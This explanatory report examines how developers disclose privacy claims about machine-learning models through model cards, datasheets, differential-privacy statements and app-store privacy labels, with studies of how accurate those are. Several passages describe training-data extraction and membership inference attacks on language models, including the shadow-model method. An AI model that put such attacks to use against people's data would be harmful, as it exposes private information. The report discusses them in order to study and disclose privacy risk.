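# Disclosing Privacy Claims about Machine-Learning Models: Model Cards, Privacy Labels and Differential Privacy Statements

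## What does a privacy claim about a trained model assert?

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. That data often includes people's posts and emails, and sometimes their medical records. A privacy claim is any public statement by a developer about how well a model, or its training method, protects those people. Examples are "We removed personal information from the training data" and "trained with differential privacy at ε = 2", although few of the people whose data was used could explain the second.

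Developers publish these claims in several kinds of document. A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its use, data, evaluation and limits. A datasheet answers a fixed list of questions about a dataset's origin, contents, collection and use. A privacy label, based on the nutrition label on food, summarizes privacy practices in a small standard table or a set of icons. Some laws require developers to publish a summary of their training data. A differential privacy statement (DP statement) sets out a mathematical guarantee, the data it covers and the assumptions behind it. A deployment registry is a public database that describes real uses of differential privacy in a common format.

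These documents have three audiences with different needs. Technical users, such as an engineer building a product on the model, want parameters and test results. Regulators want evidence they can compare with a legal standard. The people whose information is in the training data mostly want to know whether a stranger can extract it from the model, and a sentence written for the engineer may not help them.

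### How a model gives away its training data

A language model learns by predicting text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. This mostly produces general patterns, but sometimes it also lets someone recover a particular passage word for word from the model's parameters, which researchers call memorisation. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), measured memorisation increases with model size and prompt length, and is higher for passages that are either duplicated or rare. The rare passages are the privacy concern, because they may include details such as a private phone number that appears only once, whereas reciting a famous speech found on thousands of web pages harms nobody. Researchers therefore count how many training examples contain a string. In the definition that *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) adopts, a string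 is "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples, so a smaller k means a worse leak.

Some released language models reproduce text from their training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using a method that needs no knowledge of the training data. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on a one-billion-parameter model in Google's open Gemma family that was trained with differential privacy, reports detectable memorisation in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy, though less in the newer ones.

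Whether a model that does this "contains" the data is contentious. In a footnote to its report, Google denies that the model contains a copy of the data and says it is only "statistically able to generate" some of it. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects. The EDPB is less concerned with the word "contains" than with whether anyone can extract the data by reasonable means.

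A model can also reveal that a person's record was in its training data without reproducing the record. Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models tend to assign higher confidence to data they were trained on, as *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains. That paper presents a membership inference attack designed for the case where the attacker sees only the model's outputs. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original version, in which the attacker trains a number of imitation models, some with the record and some without, and learns from them how the record's presence changes a model's behavior.

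How sensitive it is to reveal that someone's record is in a dataset depends on the dataset. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) gives a mild example, a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, where anyone who can infer that Alex's record was included learns that Alex is a member. If the dataset instead covered patients of an addiction clinic, the same inference would disclose the sensitive fact itself, that Alex is a patient there.

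The attack is harder on large language models because their training sets are enormous and each example leaves only a faint trace. Natural language is also full of near-copies, so the question "was this text in the training data?" has no clear answer. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was never in the data may overlap heavily with one that was, and that a lightly reworded training text may match no string in the data but still carry the sensitive fact.

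### Four claims, and what would make each one false

Privacy claims come in four kinds, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what would refute them. The VaultGemma report is a useful example because it makes three of the four within a few pages.

"Personal data was filtered out" is a process claim, meaning that it reports something the developer did. Google, for example, says its team filtered the dataset to remove "certain personal information or other sensitive data", where "certain" limits the claim to some personal information. Such a claim is false if the developer never ran the filter or ran it over only part of the data, but not if the filter missed half the phone numbers, because the claim includes no miss rate. Readers will easily take it to mean that no personal data remains, which a single surviving home address would refute.

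"No memorisation was detected" is a claim about the result of a particular test. For VaultGemma, the team took roughly a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with differences of up to 10%. They found no matches. To refute the claim, someone would have to repeat that test and find some. If a different attack later extracted a passage, the claim would still be true, but it would matter much less. The test also does not rule out memorisation elsewhere in the training data. If the samples were drawn at random, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million, and Google's 13 trillion training tokens make some 13 billion sequences of the length VaultGemma uses.

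A formal claim, such as "trained with DP at ε = 2", asserts that a theorem holds for the training procedure. Failed attacks cannot establish the claim, because a model with no guarantee may also withstand the attacks that somebody happened to try. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) notes with some disapproval that people do call models "private" on that basis. A gap between the proof and the program refutes a formal claim, such as a bug in the noise or batches that the software shuffled where the proof assumed random sampling. Such gaps are common enough that *How to DP-fy ML* accuses many academic papers of applying differential privacy without rigour. An attack can also refute the claim if it succeeds more often than the theorem allows.

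The fourth kind of claim is the legal claim that a model is anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have good reason to make this claim. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and that queries could reveal it, intentionally or not. Regulators judge this case by case from the developer's documentation, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model on the open internet therefore faces a stricter test than one that only a company's employees can access.

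In its draft 2026 guidelines, the EDPB repeats that "insignificant" does not mean zero and warns developers against words like "anonymous" and "de-identified" where people are still identifiable. (The consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Schrodinger's data* (2026).) Unlike the other claims, the legal claim that a model is anonymous can become false after release, even if nobody changes the model, because attack techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. These developments do not change whether a filter was run or a proof is sound.

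None of the four implies the next. VaultGemma's report makes no legal claim, and its formal guarantee would not settle one, because a regulator would still have to decide whether ε = 2 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens makes the risk insignificant for a person whose data fills many such sequences.

### The definition of differential privacy

The formal claim needs unpacking, since the other three are at least in ordinary language. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy (DP) in 2006. The idea is to compare two worlds, one in which your data went into a computation and one in which it did not, and to require that the results look nearly the same. The version that machine learning uses is this inequality:

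Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **D and D′** are neighbouring datasets, which means that they differ in one privacy unit: one text sequence, for instance, or all the data of one person, depending on the guarantee.
- **M** is the computation, here the whole training run. It has to involve chance, so that the same data can yield different models.
- **S** is any set of possible results. Take, for example, all the models that complete "Alice's phone number is" with the right number.
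- **Pr** is probability over the random choices inside M. The data is fixed; only the noise varies.
- **ε** (epsilon) sets the largest factor, e^ε, by which the two probabilities may differ.
- **δ** (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that factor.

The inequality must hold for *every* pair of neighbours, in both directions, and for every S. The guarantee therefore covers the worst case, and it does not depend on what an attacker knows or how much computing power they have.

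The two probabilities are equal when ε = 0 and δ = 0, so the result does not depend on the data at all, which makes it perfectly private but useless. The probabilities may differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 7.4 at ε = 2. This factor grows exponentially with ε, reaching about 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues report that people who publish simple statistics usually keep ε below 1, while those who train deep learning models usually accept values up to 10.

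In the worst case, a computation has a probability δ, for each record, of producing a result that clearly exposes it. With n records, the expected number exposed is δ times n, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. The stated upper bound on VaultGemma's δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly above 1/n, which is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for some 13 billion sequences. This is less alarming than it looks because DP training uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, with which the guarantee weakens gradually instead of failing all at once. Still, δ is hard to judge without n. The pair (ε, δ) is also only one way to summarise the trade-off an attacker faces between missed members and false alarms. Gaussian DP describes that whole trade-off curve with a single number, μ.

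### A worked example with a coin

Randomised response, the simplest DP computation, is older than the definition of DP. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* recounts that survey researchers in the mid-twentieth century used it to deal with people lying about embarrassing things.

Suppose the question is "Have you ever cheated on your taxes?" Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

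A person who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A person who has not cheated says "yes" only when the coin flips require it, with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3. For the answer "no", the probabilities swap, so the ratio of the larger to the smaller is again 3. Therefore e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, with δ = 0.

If the interviewer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the respondent had cheated, a "yes" raises it to 25%. The answer reveals something, but a respondent who never cheated could also have given it. The survey can still estimate how common cheating is. If a share p of the population has cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 400 "yes" answers out of 1,000 suggest that p = 30%.

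If a survey asks the same person twice, with fresh coin flips each time, a cheat answers "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and an honest person does so with probability 1/16. The ratio is 9, so ε doubles to 2.2. Privacy losses add up with repeated use of the same data, and training a model uses the same data many times.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

Nobody answers questions during training, so the noise has to go somewhere else. The standard method is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary procedure for training neural networks. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the error on an example. Ponomareva and colleagues lay out the algorithm, and a single step of it goes like this:

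1. **Sample.** The program picks a random batch of training examples, giving each the same small chance.
2. **Clip.** It computes the gradient of each example separately and measures its length. If the length exceeds a limit C, it scales the gradient down to C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ·C to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size.
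4. **Update.** It moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that the noisy average indicates.

Ordinary training neither clips gradients nor adds noise, so one unusual example can pull the parameters as hard as its gradient allows. With clipping, no example can shift the sum of gradients by more than the clipping bound C, and the noise is proportional to C, so it masks the presence or absence of any single example. The model still learns patterns that thousands of examples share, because their contributions add up and the noise does not grow with them.

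The program repeats this throughout training. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in a batch and σ ≈ 0.61. This is little noise for a single step, but each sequence had only about one chance in 25,000 of being in any given batch, and this uncertainty also protects it. Privacy accounting combines the noise, sampling and number of steps into an overall bound, here ε ≤ 2.0. Once this bound holds, nothing done to the finished model can weaken it without using the training data again.

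Private training lowers a model's quality. *VaultGemma* estimates that models trained privately today are about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

### What differential privacy leaves uncovered

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that DP will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The definition of DP doesn't support that guarantee, because it only limits how much a probability can change, and any ε above zero permits some change. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 to help buyers evaluate such promises.

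DP also does not hide facts about a population. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, put the promise to the individual as "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting a study use your data. They test this promise on a smoker whose insurer knows about the smoking and raises the premium after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The smoker is affected, but Dwork and Roth attribute the harm to the finding rather than to the smoker's record, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that record. A DP guarantee therefore leaves the smoker no better protected against the inference than someone who never took part.

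European regulators make nearly the same distinction. To decide whether an inference about John Smith counts against anonymity, the EDPB suggests making it twice, once from results that include his records and once from results that do not. If the inference works equally well both times, it came from the population at large. This comparison has the same structure as the DP inequality, except that a legal judgement replaces ε.

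The guarantee also covers only a single unit of data. For VaultGemma, that unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and according to its report, two copies of the same sequence count as two units. A fact that appears in fifty sequences therefore has much weaker protection than a fact that appears in one.

Other data may have no protection at all. Many developers apply DP only to fine-tuning, the short second round of training that adapts a model to a task. The guarantee then doesn't cover pretraining, the first and far larger round, and whatever the model memorised there is still in it. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security. Even the VaultGemma model, which was pretrained entirely with DP, uses a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) that Google reused from earlier models and describes as non-private.

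A differential privacy guarantee applies to the output of training. It does not protect the raw data on the developer's servers, which needs ordinary security and access rules. Nor does it establish that the people in that data agreed to its use or knew about it. A developer could scrape a million private diaries without asking anyone, train on them at ε = 1, and publish an entirely accurate DP statement.

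## What do model cards and datasheets ask about training-data privacy?

Overlapping groups of researchers proposed model cards and datasheets in 2018, mainly out of concern about bias. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs, making almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misjudging up to a third of darker-skinned women. Privacy was a side issue, and datasheets cover it in much more depth, with about ten questions on the people in the data compared with one in a model card. Neither has a field for a DP statement.

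### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a record of one or two pages with nine sections, most of which deal with how well a model performs for different groups of people. The only privacy question, under "Ethical Considerations", is whether the model uses any sensitive data, "e.g., protected classes", which are categories such as race and sex that discrimination law covers. A developer could therefore answer the question in full without considering whether the model might output somebody's home address.

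A DP statement would fit in two places on a model card. The "Model Details" section has room for training algorithms and parameters, and Mitchell and colleagues list "privacy approaches used in model training and serving" among the extra details a developer may add. Both are optional, since the whole layout is a suggestion that developers can tailor. Mitchell and colleagues knew about differential privacy, because their proposal mentions it twice as a safeguard, once for the people in the test data and once for people whose race or gender a developer has inferred and stored, but never for the people in the training data.

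Mitchell and colleagues set a low minimum for disclosure about training data. Ideally, the developer describes it as fully as the test data. If the training data is proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, they accept basic details about how different groups are represented in it.

One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its training data, which the card labels "proprietary", included comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. The card's only concrete statement about privacy is that the program ignores a user's history when it scores a comment. This helps the person whose comment is being scored, but not the people whose comments were used for training.

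### What a datasheet covers

Gebru and colleagues organize their questions by the stages of a dataset's life, and they worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. These are the ones that bear on privacy:

| Stage | What the dataset's creator describes |
|---|---|
| Composition | Confidential material, such as patient records or private messages |
| | Whether the data identifies subpopulations, for instance by age or gender |
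| | Whether anyone could identify individuals, from this data alone or with the help of other data |
| | Sensitive details, with examples that run from religion and health to social security numbers |
| Collection | Whether the data came from the people themselves or from a third party, such as a website |
| | Whether those people received notice, and its exact wording |
| | Whether they consented, and to what wording |
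| | Whether they can withdraw consent later, or for certain uses |
| | Whether anyone has analysed the dataset's likely impact on them |
| Maintenance | Any limit on how long the data may be kept, and how the creator will enforce it |

Honest answers to these questions would give a reader a good idea of what private information the data contains. The reader still couldn't tell how much of it a model will leak, because a datasheet describes the data before anyone trains on it. If two hospitals trained models on the same patient notes, one with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and the other with no protection, the same datasheet would accompany both models. A developer could report a filter for personal information under "preprocessing", which covers the removal of records, but a datasheet has no obvious place for a DP statement about training except the "Any other comments?" line that ends each group of questions.

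*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that datasheets need only a few more questions to document security well, since they already cover outside access, sensitive data and preprocessing. That seems fair if the risk is theft of the dataset file. Memorisation is a different risk, because a model can reveal training data to users who never had access to the file.

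The questions also work only if the person filling in the form knows the answers. A survey team that recruited its own respondents can be expected to know them, but the builders of language models mostly gather text that others have already collected. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), which documents a large public collection of text for training language models, states that all the data came from third parties, typically the original hosts, and that the extent of consent "varies by dataset". This is probably as much as the compilers could honestly write in one line, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that their own emails are in the collection.

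*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) is a version of the datasheet for machine translation. It is meant for people who use a dataset but had no part in creating it, so it merges the questions on subpopulations, identifiability and sensitive data into one and asks them to explain only what they know.

### The template most developers see

Few developers work from the original papers. Most developers of open models publish them on Hugging Face, which supplies its own template.

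The word "privacy" occurs once in Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, in an optional section called "Societal Impact Assessment". Developers can use this section to explain how they tested the model for harms related to child safety, non-consensual intimate imagery, privacy and violence. The template gives one sample question for each of these except privacy.

The template recommends one or two sentences on training data and, ideally, a link to a separate card for the dataset. A DP statement could go under the general model description, in the optional section on the training procedure, or in the optional impact assessment. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, would fit in any of them, which makes it harder to compare two models.

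Each card also has a machine-readable header that visitors use to search the site. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes entries such as the license, the datasets, the model that this one was adapted from, and evaluation results, and it encourages developers to report carbon emissions. The guide has no entry for privacy, though developers can invent their own tags, such as "differential-privacy". Without an agreed tag or a place for ε, a search for private models would miss some and return others whose cards only mention the subject.

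A model card's header can convey little, as shown by the example in Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a French language model called camembert-base. Its header gives the language, the license and one dataset, "oscar". OSCAR is a huge collection of text from the web, and the header gives the people who wrote that text no other information.

None of this is required. A developer can upload a model without a card, and its page on the site will be blank.

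### What developers fill in

Two studies have surveyed the documentation that developers write on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the cards for keywords to identify each card's sections.

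Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 conference paper, using data from June 2024. They narrowed about 700,000 repositories down to 456,545 models that were ready for use. They also excluded placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts when it creates a card automatically. A simple count would treat this text as documentation.

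| Section | Cards, October 2022 | Top 100 cards, October 2022 | Usable models, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | not counted |
| Limitations or risks | 17.4% | 39% | 2.2% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | 15.9% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | 0.7% |

The fall from 17.4% to 2.2% is much smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure is a share of cards and the later one is a share of models, many of which have no card. As a share of all repositories, the 2022 figure of 17.4% would be about 7.5%. The placeholder text may explain much of the remaining gap, since Chakraborti and colleagues say that removing it gave them a far lower rate than earlier work had found. The two samples also differ, so we can't tell from these figures whether documentation got worse.

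Neither study counted statements about privacy. The closest evidence is Liang and colleagues' analysis of the topics in the limitations sections, which found disclaimers, weaknesses of the data and weaknesses of the model. The data weaknesses were mostly bias and poor coverage, meaning that the data contained too little about some people, whereas the privacy concern is that it contains too much. The 2.2% is therefore a rough estimate of how often developers discuss privacy as a risk, and it is probably too high, although some may mention a filter or a privacy test elsewhere in the card.

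Developers fill in the training section more often than any other, in 74.3% of model cards. Only about a third of these sections, or roughly a quarter of all cards, discuss the training data. The discussion can be just a note that the developer converted all the text to lower case.

Chakraborti and colleagues also found that, in a sample of 7,092 models with public training data, the odds of risk documentation were about 2.5 times as high if the developer had also reported an evaluation. Models trained on medical data were no more likely than others to have it, even though medical records are among the most sensitive data a model could memorise. Among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, the odds of risk documentation fell by about half with each standard deviation of extra accuracy. The models that attract the most attention may therefore be among the worst documented, at least on that leaderboard.

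### The largest developers

Hobbyists upload most models on Hugging Face, so these low rates might not apply to companies with legal departments and technical writers. The best comparison of such companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average fell to about 41 out of 100, from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also replaced many indicators and made some stricter.

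Training data was among the lowest-scoring areas. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including the main sources, any use of customers' data, and whether those customers received notice. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could recreate it. The scores below are for the companies' main models of mid-2025, which most of the companies have since replaced.

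| Company | Model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, meaning they did not even disclose how much data they had used.

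These scores measure openness about data, not privacy. None of the 100 indicator definitions in the 2025 edition mentions personal data, memorisation or differential privacy. Earlier editions did cover personal information, and Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists it among the topics on which companies were opaque in 2023 and 2024. Three general indicators in the 2025 edition cover how and why a company processed its data, but a company could satisfy them by describing either a filter for phone numbers or the removal of duplicate web pages.

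Openness about data sometimes works against privacy. Two of the five data-properties indicators reward a company for giving a third party direct access to its data or for describing it well enough that others can rebuild it. This is helpful when the data consists of news articles, but if it includes private messages, the senders would object to more people having access to them.

The index does include one finding directly relevant to the datasheet's question about withdrawal. According to Wan and colleagues, the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others do not explain whether deleting a user's data on request also removes it from the training data. OpenAI earned the point for this, but Anthropic lost it because its policy left unclear how a deletion request would affect models in training or future models.

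### Why developers write so little about privacy

The simplest explanation is that no template requires it, but adding a field may not be enough. The Hugging Face template gives the environmental section its own heading, five blanks and a link to a calculator, yet only 639 of the 32,111 cards in the 2022 data had such a section. Automatic model-building tools had apparently written 542 of those, so people seem to have written only 97. A privacy field might also stay mostly empty unless software filled it in. This is feasible for DP, since the training software already has the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps. A memorisation test is harder to automate, because somebody has to choose the test and run it.

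Few models have a DP guarantee, because private training reduces model quality, so most developers would also have little to report. The one-line statement "We did not use differential privacy" is still a good disclosure. If a card doesn't mention differential privacy, readers can only guess that the developer didn't use it.

The effort required is a better excuse for incomplete documentation from individuals than from larger teams. When a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models for a study by Liang and colleagues, each took about 40 minutes. That covers only the writing, and a membership inference attack that trains imitation models takes far more time and computing power. Chakraborti and colleagues found that individuals had contributed nearly 88% of the usable models on Hugging Face and that larger teams were more likely to document risks, which is consistent with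 effort being the obstacle. Hugging Face's instructions divide the work between a programmer, a project organizer and a specialist in technology's effects on society, but a developer working alone has to fill all three roles.

Cost is unlikely to be the reason at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both earned 60% of the index's points for disclosing risks and 80% for disclosing how they mitigate them, compared with averages of 32% and 37%. They evidently have people who can write this kind of document but have chosen to cover other topics.

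There is better evidence for legal risk. Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section. They moved those questions into the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. They give no numbers, but theirs is a first-hand account of people declining to answer such questions in writing.

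Describing training data has since become riskier for companies. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage it, and they point to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one. These lawsuits can also discourage privacy disclosures, because a test that looks for memorised phone numbers may also find memorised paragraphs from novels. A published memorisation rate would interest a copyright lawyer as much as a privacy regulator. A company that keeps quiet on legal advice is acting sensibly in its own interest, even if the people in the data are worse off.

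Developers have other fairly good reasons not to disclose details of their training data. A contract with a data supplier may forbid disclosure, though a company that makes this restriction clear generally still receives the point on the index. A carefully chosen mixture of data may be a competitive advantage. A detailed list of sensitive sources could also show an attacker what is worth trying to extract.

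These reasons justify withholding data sources much better than they justify withholding details of how the data is protected. A developer can publish ε, δ, the privacy unit and the share of personal details that a filter missed in a test, all without naming any website. IBM's perfect score on data shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM may have less to lose than its rivals. It puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and its customers are other companies.

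The format is also a problem because a model card describes a model, while the privacy risk depends heavily on the data. The template addresses this with a link to the dataset's own card, but the link is usually missing or useless. Chakraborti and colleagues could find the size of the training data for only 17,260 of the 456,545 usable models, less than 4%, by following links to datasets on the site. Many developers also fine-tune somebody else's model. The card may name the original, but whoever did the fine-tuning typically doesn't know what the original memorised. Some developers warn that their model may have inherited biases from the original, and the same warning would apply to memorised text.

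Customers also seem to influence how much developers disclose. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing power and other inputs. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and therefore wants assurances, whereas ordinary consumers can do little with a description of training data. IBM's advertising contrasts its models with others "trained on pirated data". Customer demand can't fully explain the difference, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 17% on data acquisition and nothing on data properties. But it may help to explain why privacy scores worse than other topics, because the people in the training data are often not the developer's customers, and most of them have no way of knowing that their data was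 used.

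## How accurate have privacy labels been?

Model cards are voluntary, and most leave out privacy. Apple has required privacy labels in its app store since December 2020 and Google since 2022, so these labels are evidence of how developers describe their own privacy practices when they have to use a standard form. Far more developers complete a label than write about risks in a model card. But in each of the main accuracy studies, more than half of the apps had at least one mismatch between the label and either the app's behavior or its privacy policy.

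### The nutrition label for privacy

In 2009 Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues proposed a "nutrition label" for privacy, a standard table whose rows list kinds of information and whose columns list how a company uses it. *We Need a Standard* (2025), which works towards a similar label for differential privacy, credits the design with simplifying complex policies and helping people find the information they need. In a follow-up study, Kelley's group compared the table and two shorter variants with ordinary privacy policies in an online test with 789 participants. According to the abstract, published by the privacy think tank FPF, people found answers faster and more accurately with the standardised formats and enjoyed reading them more.

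These tests measured how well readers could find a company's answers. They took for granted that the answers were true.

### How the app stores' labels work

When developers submit a new app or an update to Apple, they answer a questionnaire, and Apple turns the answers into a label on the app's page in the store. As of April 2024, Apple's instructions for developers, *App privacy details on the App Store*, listed 35 kinds of data in 16 groups, from email addresses to hand movements. For each kind that the app collects, the developer states the purpose, whether the data is linked to the user's identity and whether anyone uses it for tracking. Data counts as collected only if it leaves the device and someone can access it for longer than it takes to answer the request, so an app that analyses photos on the phone itself does not collect them. Developers must also declare the data that third-party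 code in their app collects.

Google's label, the Data safety section, covers 38 types of data in 14 categories and lists the data an app collects separately from the data it shares (Khatun and Bello, *Disclosure Divergence*, 2026). Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues criticised the form's generous exemptions in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024). Developers need not declare transfers to "service providers" working on their behalf, transfers of "anonymous" data, or transfers the user has agreed to in a dialog box. A label can therefore comply with Google's rules while leaving out transfers that most users would call sharing.

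Neither Apple nor Google checks every label. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* describes the information as "self-reported by the developer". MacRumors' *Apple Offers Developers Clarification on Some App Privacy Data Reporting Requirements* (2021) reports that Apple cannot verify what happens to data once it reaches the developer's servers. When the Mozilla Foundation asked Google how many apps it had reviewed for discrepancies in the past year, Google gave no number and said developers alone are responsible for accuracy. Since 2021, iPhone users have been able to turn on the App Privacy Report, which records what apps actually do. *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) quotes Apple's director of user privacy calling it "a good complement" to the labels.

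Neither Apple's nor Google's label appears to have a field for training AI. As of April 2024, Apple's label listed six purposes: two kinds of advertising, analytics, personalization, app functionality and "other purposes". A developer who trained a model on users' messages might well choose "other purposes". Google's purposes are similar. According to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*, Apple has since named third-party AI in one of its review rules, which now requires developers to disclose when they pass personal data to an outside AI company. The rule doesn't add a field to the label, and it doesn't seem to cover developers who train their own models.

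### How often the labels are wrong

The easiest way to check a label is to compare it with the developer's privacy policy. *See No Evil* (Stopper and Caltrider, 2023), a report for Mozilla, did this for the 20 most-installed free and 20 most-installed paid apps on Google Play. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read the policies of thousands of popular games and other apps, and Khatun and Bello did the same for a broad sample of Android apps.

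Running the app and recording what it sends is more informative. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran iPhone apps for three minutes each on modified phones, captured the data they sent and inferred the purpose of each transfer. Arkalakis and colleagues ran Android apps and also found that most of those that asked for consent did not respect a user's refusal. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, ran apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each. Apple provides no way to automate such tests, so they built a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse.

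| Study | Apps | Compared the label with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 iPhone apps | Data sent | 67% |
| Stopper and Caltrider | 40 Android apps | Privacy policy | 78% (40% major) |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 Android apps | Data accessed or sent | 81% |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | Privacy policy | 53% |
| | 1,711 other Android apps | Privacy policy | 61% |
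| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | Privacy policy | Over 90% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | Data sent | 58% (includes errors in policies and other declarations) |

None of these percentages is a good estimate of the error rate for a whole store. Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps and selected those of most interest, such as apps whose label and policy disagreed. Arkalakis and colleagues counted any undeclared access to data, even where Google's rules exempt it. In the Vision Pro study, 77 of the 324 apps sent no data, and 76% of the rest had a violation.

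The figure of over 90% is the least reliable. Khatun and Bello's software compares up to 28 answers per app and counts the app if even one doesn't match. In their own validation, the software found 93% of the data categories that policies listed as collected, and about 9% of the categories it reported were wrong. For an app whose policy lists six categories, that is about one mistake on average, even if the label and the policy agree perfectly. Such mistakes have much less effect on their other main result, that about a third of individual disclosures disagree.

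Tests that run the app, by contrast, miss some of the errors in privacy labels. When four students explored a sample of apps by hand, they found 122 undeclared or misdeclared uses of data. Lalaine's automated test caught only about 61% of these, partly because it couldn't get past many login screens.

A mismatch between a label and a privacy policy also doesn't show which one is wrong. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Data Privacy Labels for Most Top Apps in Google Play Store*, Google made this objection to Mozilla's study, pointing out that a company-wide policy covers many products while a label covers only one app. The objection is fair for Minecraft, which got Mozilla's lowest grade after Mozilla compared its label with the general privacy statement of its owner, Microsoft. It is weaker for Twitter, whose policy said it shared personal data with advertisers while its label mentioned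 no such sharing.

A label that agrees with the app's privacy policy can still be wrong. Xiao and colleagues found 3,281 apps that sent data without declaring it on their labels. In 2,346 of these, the privacy policy left the data out too, so a regulator who only compared the two documents would have missed the omission.

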